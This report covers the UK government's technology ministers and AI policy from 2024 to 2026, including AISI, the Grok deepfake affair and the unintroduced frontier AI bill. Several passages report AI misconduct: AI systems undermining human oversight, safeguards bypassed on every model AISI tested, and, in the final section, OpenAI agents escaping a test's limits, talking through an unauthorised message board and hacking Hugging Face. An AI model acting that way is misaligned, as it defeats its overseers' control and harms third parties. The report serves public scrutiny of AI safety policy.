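# The Starmer government's technology ministers on AI: Peter Kyle, Liz Kendall, Feryal Clark and Kanishka Narayan

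## The department and its ministers, 2024 to 2026

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the British ministry in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) policy from February 2023 to July 2026. It served Keir Starmer's Labour government for the last two of those years, when four of its ministers dealt closely with AI. Peter Kyle led the department until September 2025, and Liz Kendall led it after that. Feryal Clark was the junior minister for AI under Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan took over the AI brief when Kendall arrived. Labour had promised a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and DSIT had to prepare it. The department also handled agreements with AI companies and housed the state body that tests their models. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT, removed Kyle and Kendall from government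 and brought Narayan into cabinet meetings.

### What DSIT was and who decided what

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created DSIT and three other departments on 7 February 2023. His office's announcement, *PM: Making government deliver for the British people* (2023), argued that Britain needed a single ministry to turn scientific and technical advances into practical uses. Some later reports get the date wrong. *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the department as less than two years old when Burnham closed it, though it was nearly three and a half.

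Labour expanded DSIT in July 2024 by moving the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for AI there from the Cabinet Office, according to UKAuthority's *Feryal Clark takes ministerial role for AI and digital government*. From then on, the ministers who made policy for AI companies also had to bring AI into the government's own services.

A secretary of state heads a department and sits in the cabinet, the government's main decision-making body. The two ranks of junior minister below are ministers of state and, under them, parliamentary under-secretaries of state, according to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*. Clark and Narayan both held the lower rank at DSIT. Ministers at that level take bills through Parliament and decide individual cases and narrow issues, but according to *Government Ministers*, a guide to how the civil service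 works, they seldom make politically important decisions. So it was up to Kyle or Kendall and the prime minister, rather than Clark or Narayan, to decide whether and when to legislate on frontier AI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI models and tells the government what they can do. Sunak's government launched it, and Labour kept it inside DSIT. Lord Leong, answering for the government in the House of Lords in January 2026, said its purpose was "to deepen our understanding", in an exchange republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). AISI is not a regulator. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* noted in September 2025 that it had no statutory powers, although three-quarters of the public wanted it to have them. It relied on companies' voluntary commitments to let it test their models, and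 no court can enforce those commitments.

### Kyle and Clark, July 2024 to September 2025

Kyle became Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology on 5 July 2024, the day after the general election, and held the post until 5 September 2025, according to his government biography, *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*. According to a speaker profile by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, he had earlier worked in charities and social policy, as an aid worker in Eastern Europe and the Balkans, a Cabinet Office policy maker on social exclusion, and deputy chief executive of ACEVO, the umbrella body for the voluntary sector.

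Clark joined him as Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government. Her official page, *Feryal Clark MP*, dates the appointment to "Wednesday 9 July 2024", though 9 July was a Tuesday. She had a degree in bioinformatics from Exeter and had spent many years in local government, rising to deputy mayor of the London borough of Hackney, before she entered Parliament in 2019. In opposition she had spoken for Labour on health and then on crime.

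Feryal Clark's portfolio at DSIT had twelve items. The official list, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, includes AISI, AI regulation, AI opportunities, AI transparency and ethics, cybersecurity, digital identity, digital public services, a review of large-scale computing, and the offices that deal with patents and copyright. She had little visible influence on AI policy outside the department. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, published just after she lost the job, said she had "made little impression".

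### The reshuffle of September 2025

Starmer reshuffled his cabinet on 5 September 2025 after his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned. Kyle became Secretary of State for Business and Trade, which Times Higher Education's *Kyle promoted to business secretary as skills 'moved out of DfE'* (2025) called a promotion. Kendall replaced him at DSIT, and Clark left the government.

Few of Kyle's ministers stayed at DSIT. *Ministerial appointments* (2025), the official list, shows that Chris Bryant, the minister for telecoms and data protection, followed Kyle to the business department, and that Baroness Jones, who had covered online safety, left the government. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, stayed but took on a second post at the energy department. Two of the new ministers, Ian Murray and Liz Lloyd, also split their time between DSIT and another department.

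Kendall had been an MP since 2010 and had spent the previous fourteen months as Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, where she launched a guarantee of work or training for young people. Computer Weekly remarked on her limited experience of the technology industry. When she took over, more than a year into the Labour government, there was neither a frontier AI bill nor a consultation on one, and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI-led growth, still needed turning into projects. Transformer reported a rumour that DSIT was feuding with the energy department over power supplies for data centres. Kyle kept some involvement in AI, appearing on stage shortly after the reshuffle with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

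Narayan joined DSIT on 7 September 2025. His role, Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety), was not publicly known at first. He was 35 and had entered Parliament the year before. He had started out as a civil servant, moved to the investment bank Lazard, and then worked in venture capital at Atomico and Clocktower while serving as Labour's head of technology policy.

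People in the field were pleased with Narayan. Leo Ringer, an investor and former government adviser, told Transformer that Narayan had understood his brief "from day one". Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, said he and Narayan had discussed loss of control over AI models and their misuse, and that he had found Narayan concerned and open-minded. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, a large backer of work on AI risk, where Narayan's head of office had once been a fellow. Transformer also questioned how much a junior minister could do, though it thought Narayan might have more freedom to act than Clark because Kendall seemed less interested in AI than in other subjects.

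Narayan's remit was also criticised as too wide, according to *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty, 2026), which does not say who made the criticism. It covered fewer areas than Clark's. The official list of his responsibilities, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, has six: AI opportunities, AISI, the Intellectual Property Office, semiconductors, "Tech for Growth" and online safety. But online safety alone was a lot of work. *Kanishka Narayan*, a profile by Dods Political Intelligence, a firm that tracks policy for clients, credits him with new rules on cyberflashing and on encouraging serious self-harm, a plan for media literacy, and work on the consultation about children's use of social media. Kendall led on the biggest online safety measure, a ban on social media for under-16s, while Narayan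 became the minister most publicly associated with computing capacity and AI adoption.

Narayan answered for AI regulation in practice, although his list of responsibilities, unlike Clark's, had no separate line for it. He gave evidence on human rights and AI regulation in February 2026 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026), and in May he answered an MP's question on responsible AI development (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

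### The end of DSIT, July 2026

Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July 2026. Stanciuc gives the date as 21 July, but Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*, published on the 21st, places his speech outside 10 Downing Street on the previous day. The government's biographies also give 20 July as the end of Kendall's post (*The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*) and the start of Narayan's new one (*The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*). The written statement to Parliament on breaking up DSIT followed on the 21st.

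Kyle, ten months into his time as Business Secretary, lost his job, as did Kendall. Vallance also left. *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the official list, records all three departures. Kendall had answered MPs' questions on DSIT's work twelve days earlier. *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* (Young, 2026) reports her parting statement, in which she defended her drive for "sovereign control" over AI and predicted that the social media ban would be one of Labour's lasting achievements.

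Burnham divided DSIT's work among three parts of government, and a fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, sets out most of the detail:

- Science and innovation went to the business department under Jonathan Reynolds, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The Sovereign AI Fund, which backs AI capability that Britain can control or rely on, went with them.
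- The culture department, with "Digital" restored to its name, took online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service.
- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. There a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would house an AI Taskforce.

The government reasoned that technology is "not a separate sector" and belongs in every ministry's work. Whitehall politics may also have influenced the decision. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time': Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* traced it to the Cabinet Office, and Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials there had resented losing the digital teams in 2024.

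Narayan rose one rank, to Minister of State (Minister for Artificial Intelligence), with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST. He was the first AI minister to attend cabinet. He is not a full member, although several headlines called him a cabinet-level minister, and as Dods Political Intelligence points out, he lacks a secretary of state's departmental authority and control of spending. Kyle and Kendall, whose wider briefs included AI, had both been full members with their own department and budget.

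That trade drew mixed reactions, often from the same person. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the appointment "fantastic". Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, told ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* that Narayan would have "real leverage" across Whitehall, but warned that Britain must not pause during the reorganisation. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, thought abolishing the department was "clearly a bad thing" but said that if anyone in cabinet could make up for it, it was Narayan. His group and techUK had lobbied against the break-up before Burnham confirmed it.

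In the House of Lords on 21 July, Lord Clement-Jones asked what abolition would mean for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026). One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", and another said that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Baroness Anderson, replying for the Cabinet Office, said that science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" and that the new arrangement would make government more coherent.

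The fullest case against her came in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, by Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government think tank. Dunlop granted that DSIT had struggled for influence at first and that the 2024 transfer of digital teams had caused trouble. But she argued that the department had just got through these problems when Burnham made everyone start again, and that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. She also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change how departments worked when it was in the Cabinet Office.

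The critics disagree on that last point. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes the same digital service as a considerable early success and credits the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments. If Ball is right, Narayan's new base should help him with AI adoption, and the mistake was to send the digital service to a ministry with little clout. Ball also criticises DSIT itself, quoting Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, on its low morale and slow progress.

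Much of the early worry was that nobody knew who was responsible for what. Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to three secretaries of state to ask. According to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026), she thought spreading technology policy across government "has merit", but feared that important issues would become a lower priority.

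In late November 2026, Narayan's official page listed his responsibilities at BIST as AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, robotics, AI for science and sovereign AI. At the Cabinet Office, it listed AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AISI, public sector adoption and, jointly with the Treasury, an AI Economics Institute. He was no longer responsible for online safety. His brief covers more AI work than Ball expected in July, but it still excludes the digital service and the Incubator for AI, which would do much of the practical work in public services.

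The Taskforce has an odd chain of command. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the press release that launched it on 24 July, names Narayan as its leader and Vallance, who had left ministerial office four days earlier, as its chair. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. In October Narayan announced measures against AI-assisted cyber-attacks, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026), and he was still AI minister in early December.

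## The dangers the ministers named, from loss of control to Grok's deepfakes

Peter Kyle gave his fullest account of the dangers of AI on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. In the published text, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he first rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that AI would bring growth, jobs and a smaller, more efficient state. He then said none of this was possible unless the government dealt with the risks, because businesses will only use AI if they trust it. Liz Kendall and Kanishka Narayan later made the same argument about trust, but they talked mostly about harms people were already experiencing, whereas Kyle warned of catastrophe.

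### Kyle's warning in Munich

Some of the harms Kyle described in Munich had already happened. He said that state-backed hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and that fraudsters had stolen $25 million by using live deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people, to pose as bank officials on a video call.

Kyle then described what AISI had learned from testing AI models. In 2024, for the first time, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. AISI had also found that people could get around the safeguards of every model it tested, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. This makes the first finding more worrying. Still, answering questions is a long way from building a weapon, and Kyle did not claim AI had helped anyone build one.

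Kyle then said that losing control of advanced AI, and particularly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

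A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes two ways this could happen. People might stop supervising AI properly, because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow or because competition pushes them to automate too much. Or AI systems might actively undermine human control, because someone designed them to or because they pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to the briefing, experts agreed that the AI of the time could not do this, but disagreed about when, if ever, it would become a serious risk.

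Kyle warned about how bad loss of control would be. He did not estimate how likely it was, and said that nobody yet knew the full extent of the risk. He wanted to avoid loss of control at all costs, but the AISI tests he relied on could not stop a company from releasing a model, and he reassured companies that the testing was "not a barrier to market access".

He had been milder three months earlier, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). Lord Strasburger asked him how seriously he took Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who warns that humanity could lose control of it. Kyle said the potential dangers "have to be taken very seriously", but added there was "nothing inevitable" about how AI would develop.

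Kyle also spoke to the committee about trust, drawing a lesson from the dispute over genetically modified crops. Before the election he had talked to Lord Sainsbury, a former science minister, about how the government of the day handled it. Kyle concluded that the government had got the argument wrong and that British science was still suffering as a result. He feared the same could happen with AI if people did not believe it was safe and the state would respect their privacy. This is a good reason to take safety seriously, but it gives ministers most reason to act on the dangers that worry the public most, which may not be the most serious ones.

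### From safety to security

Kyle also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the Munich speech. He gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess whether the scientific abilities of frontier AI had military as well as civilian uses. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, and said that Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. The government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on the same day.

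Kyle said that bias and freedom of speech were outside AISI's remit, a change from what he had told a Lords committee in November. The committee's chair, Baroness Brown, had pointed out that if a company has never appointed a woman or a black person, its hiring algorithm may put forward only white men. Kyle agreed, and named AISI among the resources that could help the government design fairer systems. In his letter of 24 February 2025 to the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, he said that other parts of his department would deal with bias. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system is safe and does what its makers say.

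Critics saw the new name as a retreat from safety. Kyle told Onwurah that it "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on the renaming, he promised that AISI's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the press release also called the renaming a "reset", which is hard to reconcile with those assurances. It listed weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse as AISI's concerns, and left out loss of control.

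AISI continued its research on loss of control after it was renamed. The House of Lords Library describes two teams working on it. One designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human oversight, for example by having an AI monitor flag suspicious behaviour for a person to check. The other funds research on alignment, which means getting AI to do what people intend. The critics had a point about bias, but the evidence supports Kyle on loss of control.

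Narayan gave another reason for the new name a year later, when Onwurah asked him about it at the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He stressed that AI mattered increasingly to national security, and said the change had probably helped AISI attract certain kinds of talent. He acknowledged that his account was second-hand, since Kyle had made the decision before he arrived.

### Kendall and the Grok affair

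Kendall's biggest confrontation over AI was about sexualised images made with Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In December 2025 Musk announced a feature for editing images with Grok, and users soon began sexualising photographs of real women and children.

On 12 January, Kendall told MPs that the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images online, had reported "criminal imagery" of children as young as 11 (*Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). She also described reports of pictures showing women tied up and gagged, bruised or covered in blood. In February, a letter to Kendall from 48 signatories, published as TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026), cited an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had generated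 three million photorealistic sexualised images.

Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X replied in time. It also limited the image tool to paying subscribers, which made ministers angrier. LBC reported that the prime minister's spokesman accused X of turning the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

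Kendall responded to the paywall on 9 January in DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026). She wanted Ofcom to set out its next steps in "days not weeks", and promised to back the regulator if it decided to have the service blocked in Britain. Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. If it found that X had broken the law, it could fine the company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to restrict access to the site.

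Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime, and Parliament had voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create or request one. But ministers still had not brought the second offence into force. On 9 January Kendall said this would happen in the coming weeks, and on 12 January she told MPs it would happen that week. She also said she would make the new crime a "priority offence", which obliges platforms to take active steps against such images instead of waiting for complaints.

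Some MPs wanted the government to stop using X. Kendall said she understood why and would keep the matter under review, but pointed out that X had 19 million users in Britain and that more than a quarter of them got their news mainly from it.

X placed new restrictions on Grok's image generation before Ofcom had made any finding against the company. Starmer told MPs on 14 January that he had heard that morning that X was "acting to ensure full compliance with UK law", according to Holyrood's *X acting to comply with UK law, says Keir Starmer* (2026). City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Kendall welcomed the restrictions but said Ofcom still had to establish the facts.

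Kendall had told MPs that Ofcom's investigation into X "must not take months and months", but it was still open, with no findings, when Ofcom updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October, almost three months after she left office. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's duties to children to concentrate on illegal content, and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

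### New powers over chatbots

The affair also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom said on 3 February that it was investigating X but not xAI, and that the Online Safety Act limited what it could do about illegal images created by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). A month later, two ministers in the Lords explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that the Act covers AI services that count as search engines or that let users share content with each other. A chatbot that does neither, and answers only from its own model, falls outside it. Ofcom could therefore ask how X dealt with the Grok images that people posted there, but had much less power over a separate app that made the same images.

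Kendall and Narayan had been looking at chatbots before the Grok affair. In December 2025 Narayan invited MPs to tell him about any gaps in the Act that led to real risks. On 25 February he still seemed unsure how much the problem mattered. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act already covered a lot of the risk and that there was a "theoretical possibility" of gaps. That understated the problem, because Ofcom had said three weeks earlier that the law was limiting a live investigation.

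The government's answer was to add new powers and offences to a bill on crime that was already going through Parliament. It became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) and the other published accounts describe these main measures on AI and intimate images:

- Companies must take down intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of being told about them, and must stop people from uploading them again.
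- "Nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people, become illegal to supply. Kendall had promised this ban in January.
- It becomes a crime to have AI models optimised to make child abuse images, a plan Kyle had mentioned in Munich more than a year earlier. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the child abuse measures, notes that such models often produce the likeness of real children.
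- The secretary of state can make regulations that bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act and require their providers to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content.

The last of these is an unusually broad power. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Parliament approved the power before anyone had written the duties. Hanson and Levitt argued that leaving these details until later would let the government consult properly and then move quickly.

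The government has not moved very quickly. The power changes nothing for chatbot companies until a minister makes the regulations. The culture department, which took over online safety when DSIT closed, only began consulting on them on 8 December 2026. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives people seven weeks to respond. A year after Musk announced the feature, the Act still had the same gaps in its coverage of chatbots.

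### Kendall on jobs

Kendall's other main worry was AI's effect on work. She told MPs in December 2025 that many people feared what AI would mean for their jobs, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025). She said Britain could seize AI's opportunities only if the government kept children safe online and made sure workers had the right skills.

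Kendall (2026) was blunter in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, her first on AI as Secretary of State, on 28 January 2026. She told an audience in the City of London that "Some jobs will go" and that others would replace them. She said people were already worried about entry-level jobs for graduates in finance, business and law, and about hospitality and retail. She said that as robotics improved, AI could affect a much wider range of work, including in the public sector. She did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, or how soon.

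To prepare for this, Kendall announced a Future of Work Unit inside DSIT. It would study how AI was affecting employment and work with the Treasury and the departments for work, education and business to draw up a plan of practical help. The Confederation of British Industry and the Trades Union Congress, which represent employers and unions, agreed to join its panel of experts. She also raised the government's target for training workers in AI skills from 7.5 million to 10 million by 2030. Over a million courses had already been delivered, but many were short, and a six-week course for beginners will not do much for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

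Kendall did not mention loss of control in the Bloomberg speech. She praised AISI's technical expertise as an advantage that would help Britain set standards for AI, whereas Kyle had presented the institute as a defence against serious threats. The audiences may partly explain the difference, since Kyle was speaking at a security conference and Kendall to people in business and finance. But it also fits the priorities she had given MPs in December, which were growth, better public services, and children's safety and skills. She had told them that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's. That was fair on growth and public services, but her list did not include the dangers of advanced AI that he had warned about in Munich.

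### Narayan on superintelligence and present harms

Narayan answered when MPs asked Kendall's department about the most extreme risks. One asked how the government was monitoring the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. In his written answer of 3 December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about both AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of developing them "must be taken seriously". He named loss of control among the risks that AISI was studying. He promised further steps "where required" but did not specify them. The government refused to back a ban on superintelligence.

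A week later Narayan closed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. He told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and that AI companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards (Narayan, 2025, *AI Safety*). He gave cyber-attacks and biological weapons as examples of the risks. He also defended the government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use.

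Onwurah reminded Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that, according to AISI's latest report, testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Kyle had said the same in Munich a year earlier. Narayan replied that he would "never be in a position of complacency" about it, but that AISI's expertise and its early access to models gave him some assurance. AISI does help companies fix particular weaknesses, but it could still defeat the safeguards of every model it had tested.

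In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". An MP then asked the department about McCallum's phrase, and Narayan replied on 17 December, in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2025), that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". He pointed to AISI's Alignment Project, which had up to £15 million for research.

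He sounded quite different on 25 February 2026, just after returning from an AI summit in India. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Sunak's government had launched AISI, had been "a very insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk" and the opportunities of AI. He said the 250,000 people at the summit in India had talked about current harms, such as threats to children and violence against women and girls, and called this "a very helpful shift". He also said that AI was not "some radically new magical thing" but a significant advance in an existing kind of method. Onwurah answered that its impacts were new even if the technology was not.

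Narayan still cared about loss of control. He told the same committee that Britain continued to fund alignment research and had helped to launch the new edition of Bengio's report in India. But calling the risk "super long-term" played it down, and AISI was using much stronger language, close to what Kyle had said in Munich. In its December 2025 report, which a peer quoted in a debate published as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, AISI warned that in the worst case AI models behaving in unintended ways could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

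The government also seems to have had trouble defining loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, it had commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for such an emergency, and one of RAND's main recommendations, in July 2025, was that governments and AI developers should agree on a clear definition. In February 2026 an MP asked how Kendall's department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's reply of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026), answered neither question. He repeated that many experts took the possibility seriously, and said the Alignment Project now had up to £27 million.

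## The promised law on frontier AI

Labour fought the July 2024 general election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2026 the Labour government had still not introduced a bill to do this.

The promise weakened almost immediately. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) compares the manifesto with the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. According to *From Sunak to Starmer* (Nover), Starmer had planned to announce a bill in that speech, but the government pulled it at the last minute without saying why. On 26 July Peter Kyle said he remained committed to legislation and would "shortly" launch a consultation on it.

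### Kyle's narrow bill

At a meeting at the end of July 2024, Kyle told technology firms that he would not bring in a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster slang for a bill to which everyone adds their own measures, Computing reported. His bill would deal only with the most advanced models. That autumn, at the Financial Times' Future of AI summit, he promised to legislate in 2025, according to Tech Monitor. He said the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI, then part of his department, into an arm's-length body, which would give it some independence from ministers.

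OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to let governments evaluate their models before release. But a company could change its mind, hand a model over late or give testers less access than they wanted. Kyle's bill would have made access a legal duty. He also wanted to make companies release their safety data. Neither duty would have given anyone the power to block a release, so a company could still have released a model that did badly in AISI's tests.

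Independence would have made it harder for ministers to change what AISI does. Kyle had been able to rename the institute and narrow its remit in a single speech in February 2025. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), that a future government could repurpose AISI or shut it down overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent body under statute. Such a law would force a hostile government to go through Parliament before doing either.

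### Delay and the copyright dispute

The bill did not appear in early 2025. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that the government had put it off until the summer for fear of a backlash from the new Trump administration. In March, TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* described the delay as one of several signs that the government's priorities had changed. The AI Opportunities Action Plan made little mention of safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris.

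The consultation did not appear either. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the department when it would publish one on frontier AI. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025), she quotes the department's reply that departments were "working proactively with regulators". It gave no date. MPs still had no date when Feryal Clark, whose responsibilities included AI regulation, left office in September 2025. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had said that summer that the government remained committed to AI legislation, in exactly the words Kyle had used a year earlier.

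By then Kyle had postponed the bill again. In June 2025 Tech Monitor, citing The Guardian, said the bill would take at least another year because he now wanted a fuller law that covered copyright as well as safety. It would not be ready for the next King's Speech, expected in May 2026.

Kyle had proposed letting AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians including Paul McCartney and Kate Bush supported campaigns against this, and peers tried to add protections for rights holders to a separate bill on data. Elton John called the existing approach "thievery on a high scale", according to Computing's *Government passes Data Bill after long legislative battle*. The government rejected the peers' amendment, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and pointed to a separate consultation on copyright and to a future AI bill. The data bill passed,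 but Kyle had now brought the bitter dispute over copyright into an AI bill that he had promised to keep short.

Liz Kendall gave up the opt-out proposal in March 2026. In July, a minister told the Lords that it did not have the support of the creative industry, the technology industry or peers, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. The government planned to take the matter forward "over the summer and beyond", but it did not bring back the frontier AI bill.

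### Kendall and Narayan: regulation at the point of use

Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reported that Kendall all but confirmed in early December 2025, three months after taking over, that there would be no AI bill. Kanishka Narayan was more guarded. When an MP asked him for a timetable, he replied on 19 January 2026 that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", but that it would not hesitate to act if the evidence called for it.

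Both ministers preferred regulation at the point of use, which means applying existing law to whoever uses an AI system. An employer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, must already obey equality and data protection law. Kendall's department wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026 and asked each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Relying on existing regulators makes sense for most AI, since a medicines regulator knows more about drugs than a new AI regulator would. But this approach does much less about a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it.

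The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would create "sandboxes", schemes that let companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that industry groups welcomed the plan but said businesses still lacked clarity. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, worried that after a successful trial ministers could permanently remove the rules that had been relaxed.

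A week after the speech, Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson, asked Narayan in the Commons where the AI bill was. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), he replied instead that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. Narayan cited regulation at the point of use and the new powers over chatbots, and said the voluntary arrangements were in addition to these. But neither the regulation nor the chatbot powers oblige a company to let AISI test a frontier model.

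Lord Harper, a Conservative, got a fuller answer in the Lords debate of 4 June. He said he had not heard the government explain why it had changed its approach, and asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, to do so. She said that AI was a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understood the risks in their own sectors. This is a reasonable argument against one law for all AI, but it doesn't explain why Labour dropped a law for a handful of companies. Ministers usually say that "most" AI systems, or the "vast majority", should be regulated at the point of use, and Kyle's bill would have dealt with the few others.

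### Pressure on Burnham's government

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got past the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. She asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) what it meant for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' own testing before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering new legal requirements, and requested a reply by 18 September.

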